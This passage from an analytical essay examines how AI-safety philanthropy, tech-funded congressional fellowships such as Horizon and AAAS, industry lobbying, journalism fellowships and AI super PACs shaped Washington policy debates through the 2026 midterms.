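Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the AAAS, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Seven weeks later Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described a new AAAS group of six AI fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of its money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the idea to the head of the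 AAAS in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute. By October the fellows were working in Senate offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

The AAAS said that the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. Stretton still objected, and compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. His case is much stronger here than against Horizon, because these companies would have to obey the laws in question. The Senate's rule about a funding "company or industry" also describes them exactly.

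TechCongress is a better model. It began with money from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it took no corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, recruited people with a general interest in technology policy and treated an applicant who wanted to work only on AI as "a red flag". That makes the programme less useful to a donor with a particular cause. Horizon has a policy of refusing donors who seek specific policy outcomes, but it still recruited mainly for AI and biotechnology, the subjects its first funder had chosen.

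The programmes are not fully separate either, because Horizon has helped to pay for both of those its director cited as precedents. It gave $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds", to help launch the AAAS's AI group. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, records $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress.

Disclosing who funds a fellow does not remove a conflict of interest. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows whom it openly described as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the arrangement was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical, but he considered outside fellowships the least bad option if Congress would not pay for its own experts. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under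 a third were able to. In 2026, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asked in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* why Congress borrowed brainpower that it "can just hire".

### Complaints from the other side

Some people in AI safety have the opposite worry, that many of Horizon's staff and fellows are not especially concerned about extinction and that donors who are concerned have not noticed. One of them, after a brief review of Horizon's work, thought it slightly more likely than not that the organisation does more harm than good. Others in the field recommend giving to it. Its defenders reply that Horizon has never claimed to be an organisation for preventing extinction and would be deceiving people if it secretly acted as one. The complaints are informal and rest on personal impressions, but they are hard to reconcile with Raji's description of a tight-knit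 network that is "so homogenous" in its ideology.

They do not show that the funder has no influence. Another critic in the same circles suspects that Horizon would agree to almost any request from Open Philanthropy about Horizon's public messaging. The critic also thinks Horizon's funding would be at risk if it became closely associated with the political right, for instance if a prominent Republican credited the fellowship. This is one person's guess about how the foundation behaves, but an organisation that gets a large share of its income from one source has reason to avoid displeasing that source. A rule against accepting instructions does not prevent this kind of influence when the funder doesn't need to give any.

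## What happened to AI money and influence in Washington afterwards?

In May 2024, seven months after his first story on Open Philanthropy, Bordelon reported that its opponents were winning. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign against strict safety rules, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Their lobbyists argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger to humanity, and that strict rules would give America's lead to China. According to the Center for AI Safety, Politico put the campaign's cost at "tens of millions of dollars". IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, said his side had outmanoeuvred the safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington.

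Bordelon's examples included the two chairs of the House task force on AI. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" and thought more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced models were so dangerous. Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by such models and had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. He now said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

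Open Philanthropy's network probably got early access to offices that had not made up their minds, then lost ground when companies with far more lobbyists took an interest. If it had controlled AI policy in Washington by October 2023, it is hard to see how it could have lost that control by the following May. But much of the evidence that the companies won comes from their own lobbyists. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that September that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's lobbying campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving. Most bills in Congress fail anyway, so the lobbying may not have been the reason.

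### Mowshowitz's answer to the series

Mowshowitz responded to the May story in his weekly newsletter, *AI #64: Feel the Mundane Utility* (2024), and this time he addressed Bordelon's earlier reporting directly. He suggested that at least three of the earlier articles could be described as an "AI Doomer Dark Money Astroturf Update". He considered them "obviously disingenuous to those who know", though some of his sources thought they had turned people in Washington against effective altruists. He wrote sarcastically that "I for one am shocked" by Bordelon's new finding that the biggest spender was Big Tech, which wanted to avoid regulation.

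Mowshowitz saw the new story as an attempt to rescue the old ones. According to the new story, the philanthropies had dominated the debate until the companies fought back. He found it absurd to claim that the companies had been outspent until a few months earlier. He also complained of a double standard. Nvidia was lobbying for its own profit, as companies do, and nobody called that a conspiracy, but people had described the same activities in "explicitly conspiratorial terms" when the aim was safety. When Google and OpenAI said they were open to regulation, people alleged a grand conspiracy, though in his view the two companies had spent no money to bring regulation about.

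Mowshowitz was clearly right about the number of people involved. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people lobbying on AI in 2023, while Bordelon had found somewhat more than a dozen fellows. Many of those lobbyists probably spent little of their time on AI, but the gap is still enormous. His case on money is less clear, and depends on how much of Open Philanthropy's $330 million for AI safety counts as an attempt to influence Washington.

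The complaint about a double standard is a fair criticism of Politico's headline and of the readers who went further than the headline did. It is less fair to Bordelon, who had also reported on fellows funded by Google and Microsoft. Journalists also had a good reason to treat Horizon differently, because few people outside Washington had heard of it. Everyone expects Nvidia to lobby for its own interests, and Nvidia's lobbyists have to register.

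Time reported that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly favoured regulation but tended to ask for "very permissive or voluntary" rules in private. This reporting, which the Center for AI Safety also summarised, supports Mowshowitz's doubts about a plot to capture the regulators, because a company that wanted to use regulation to shut out competitors would have asked for strict rules.

### The charge returns

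In November 2025, the conservative Washington Examiner revived the case against Horizon in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The main concern had shifted from licensing to export controls on advanced chips. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

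The Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped.

This is more specific than anything Bordelon reported about the Senate, since it connects one bill to one office that had a fellow. But national security hawks also want to keep advanced chips from China, so Banks may not have needed persuading. Horizon again denied promoting particular policies. A person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

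The article also repeated Stretton's charge that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. Export controls are a poor example of this, because Nvidia, which sells the chips, would lose customers. Anthropic, however, does support tighter controls.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* then described the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, and the center's fellowship had grown from seven people in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects, but it did not compare the articles with other technology reporters' work.

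Many of the Examiner's examples were about harms AI already causes, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. In 2023 Raji and others had feared that the same funders were drawing attention away from harms like these. The Examiner now presented coverage of them as something the funders were paying for. Its account concerns newsrooms rather than Congress, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the money always draws attention away from present harms.

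A more serious case came to light in December, when Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News about a story on the company's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. A Tarbell fellow had written the story, and one of the groups in it, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI objected to the reporter's funding rather than the story's content. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

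Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the centre never directs coverage, and called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, speaking for Coefficient Giving, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before hosting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

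NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. It left out a relevant fact about funding, which hadn't happened with Horizon's first fellows, and a single added note corrected the omission.

### Grants, lobbying and elections

By this time, AI companies and their investors were also preparing to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, launched in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South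 Carolina*. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

The table lists these sums alongside the foundation's grants and the companies' lobbying. The foundation's figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors in the field. The lobbying total is from Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and Leading the Future's plans are from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced the total of its gifts.

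| Who spent or gave | Sum | When | Kind of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 2025 | Grants for AI safety | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Coefficient Giving, expected | $1 billion | 2026 | Grants for AI safety | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Organisations lobbying on AI | $130 million, a record | 2025 | Lobbying | Bloomberg Government |
| Leading the Future, planned | $125 million | 2026 | Elections | Bloomberg Government |
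| AI super PACs on both sides | $79 million | 2026 midterms, including primaries | House and Senate races | Stan |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million | 2026 | Public education and policy | Anthropic |

The foundation's $400 million paid for AI safety work of every kind, including technical research that has nothing to do with Congress, so comparing the sums doesn't show that it is by far the strongest force in AI policy or that Bordelon understated his case. The bulletin's compilers also warn that some money may appear twice in their list, because one funder gives to another.

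The lobbying total is also uncertain, because a company reports what it spent on lobbying each quarter and which issues it raised, but does not divide the money among those issues. "There is no such thing as an AI client," the lobbyist Keenan Austin Reed told Bloomberg Government, because every client now has some interest in AI. Some clients want government contracts and have no view on safety rules.

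Election money is easy to count twice. The $80 million reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (June 2026) already included Anthropic's first $20 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the political giving of AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, which combines Anthropic's money with that of its opponents. This makes sense for a group that wants less corporate money of any kind in elections, but the total doesn't show how much went to each side.

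Anthropic also barred the use of either gift to influence the election of any candidate, although Bloomberg's headline mentioned "candidates who favor AI safety". This has limited effect because Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on public education and keep other donations for campaigns. The group is also a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the public may never learn where much of its other money came from. Skaggs's complaint about hidden backers applies more strongly to Public First Action than to the first Horizon fellows.

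Even accurate totals would measure different things. A lobbyist gets meetings, a super PAC buys advertisements, and a fellow works full-time in an office for a year. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary, enough to pay about 200 Horizon fellows for a year at the base salary of $105,000. Mowshowitz was right that the companies had far more lobbyists, but a few well-placed fellows could still have had a great deal of influence at little cost.

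### What the companies' money bought

In the New York race, the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act, a state AI law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of AI regulation.

After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in those races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

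White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, and that most of the money spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans its own side backed in close races also lost.

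The Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of spending. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters were also angry about data centres. Mowshowitz had written in May 2024 that AI was very unpopular and regulating it very popular, and the elections seem to support this. But according to polling quoted by Campaign Legal Center, people who oppose a data centre near their home mostly cite the environment and their quality of life, so they do not necessarily share his fear of extinction.

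Anthropic has moved closer to the position of Open Philanthropy's grantees since 2023, when its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing. By July 2026 it wanted governments to "have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. In February, Anthropic (2026) had denied that the policies it was funding were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Raji's objection that such rules favour big companies still applies.

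### Horizon and the foundation now

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew after the bad publicity. Its *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training or being placed that year, the largest group so far. Horizon has since invited applications for 2027, again for posts in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Congress was also still accepting fellows from other programmes. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists a 2026 group of fifteen.

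Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Tax data on Grantable shows no gift from Good Ventures after 2023, but the largest gifts for 2024 came through donor-advised funds, so they could be from new or earlier donors.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it said the new name reflects its work with several donors and reported directing over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures. Tani mentioned the change alongside the foundation's annoyance at Politico's stories and its hiring of more political communications staff, and both accounts may be true.

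The foundation's AI safety grants in 2025 alone exceeded the total Semafor had counted up to autumn 2023. By February 2026, the foundation had been paying for AI policy work in Washington for seven years, yet when Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action that month, it complained that there was still "no federal framework on the horizon".
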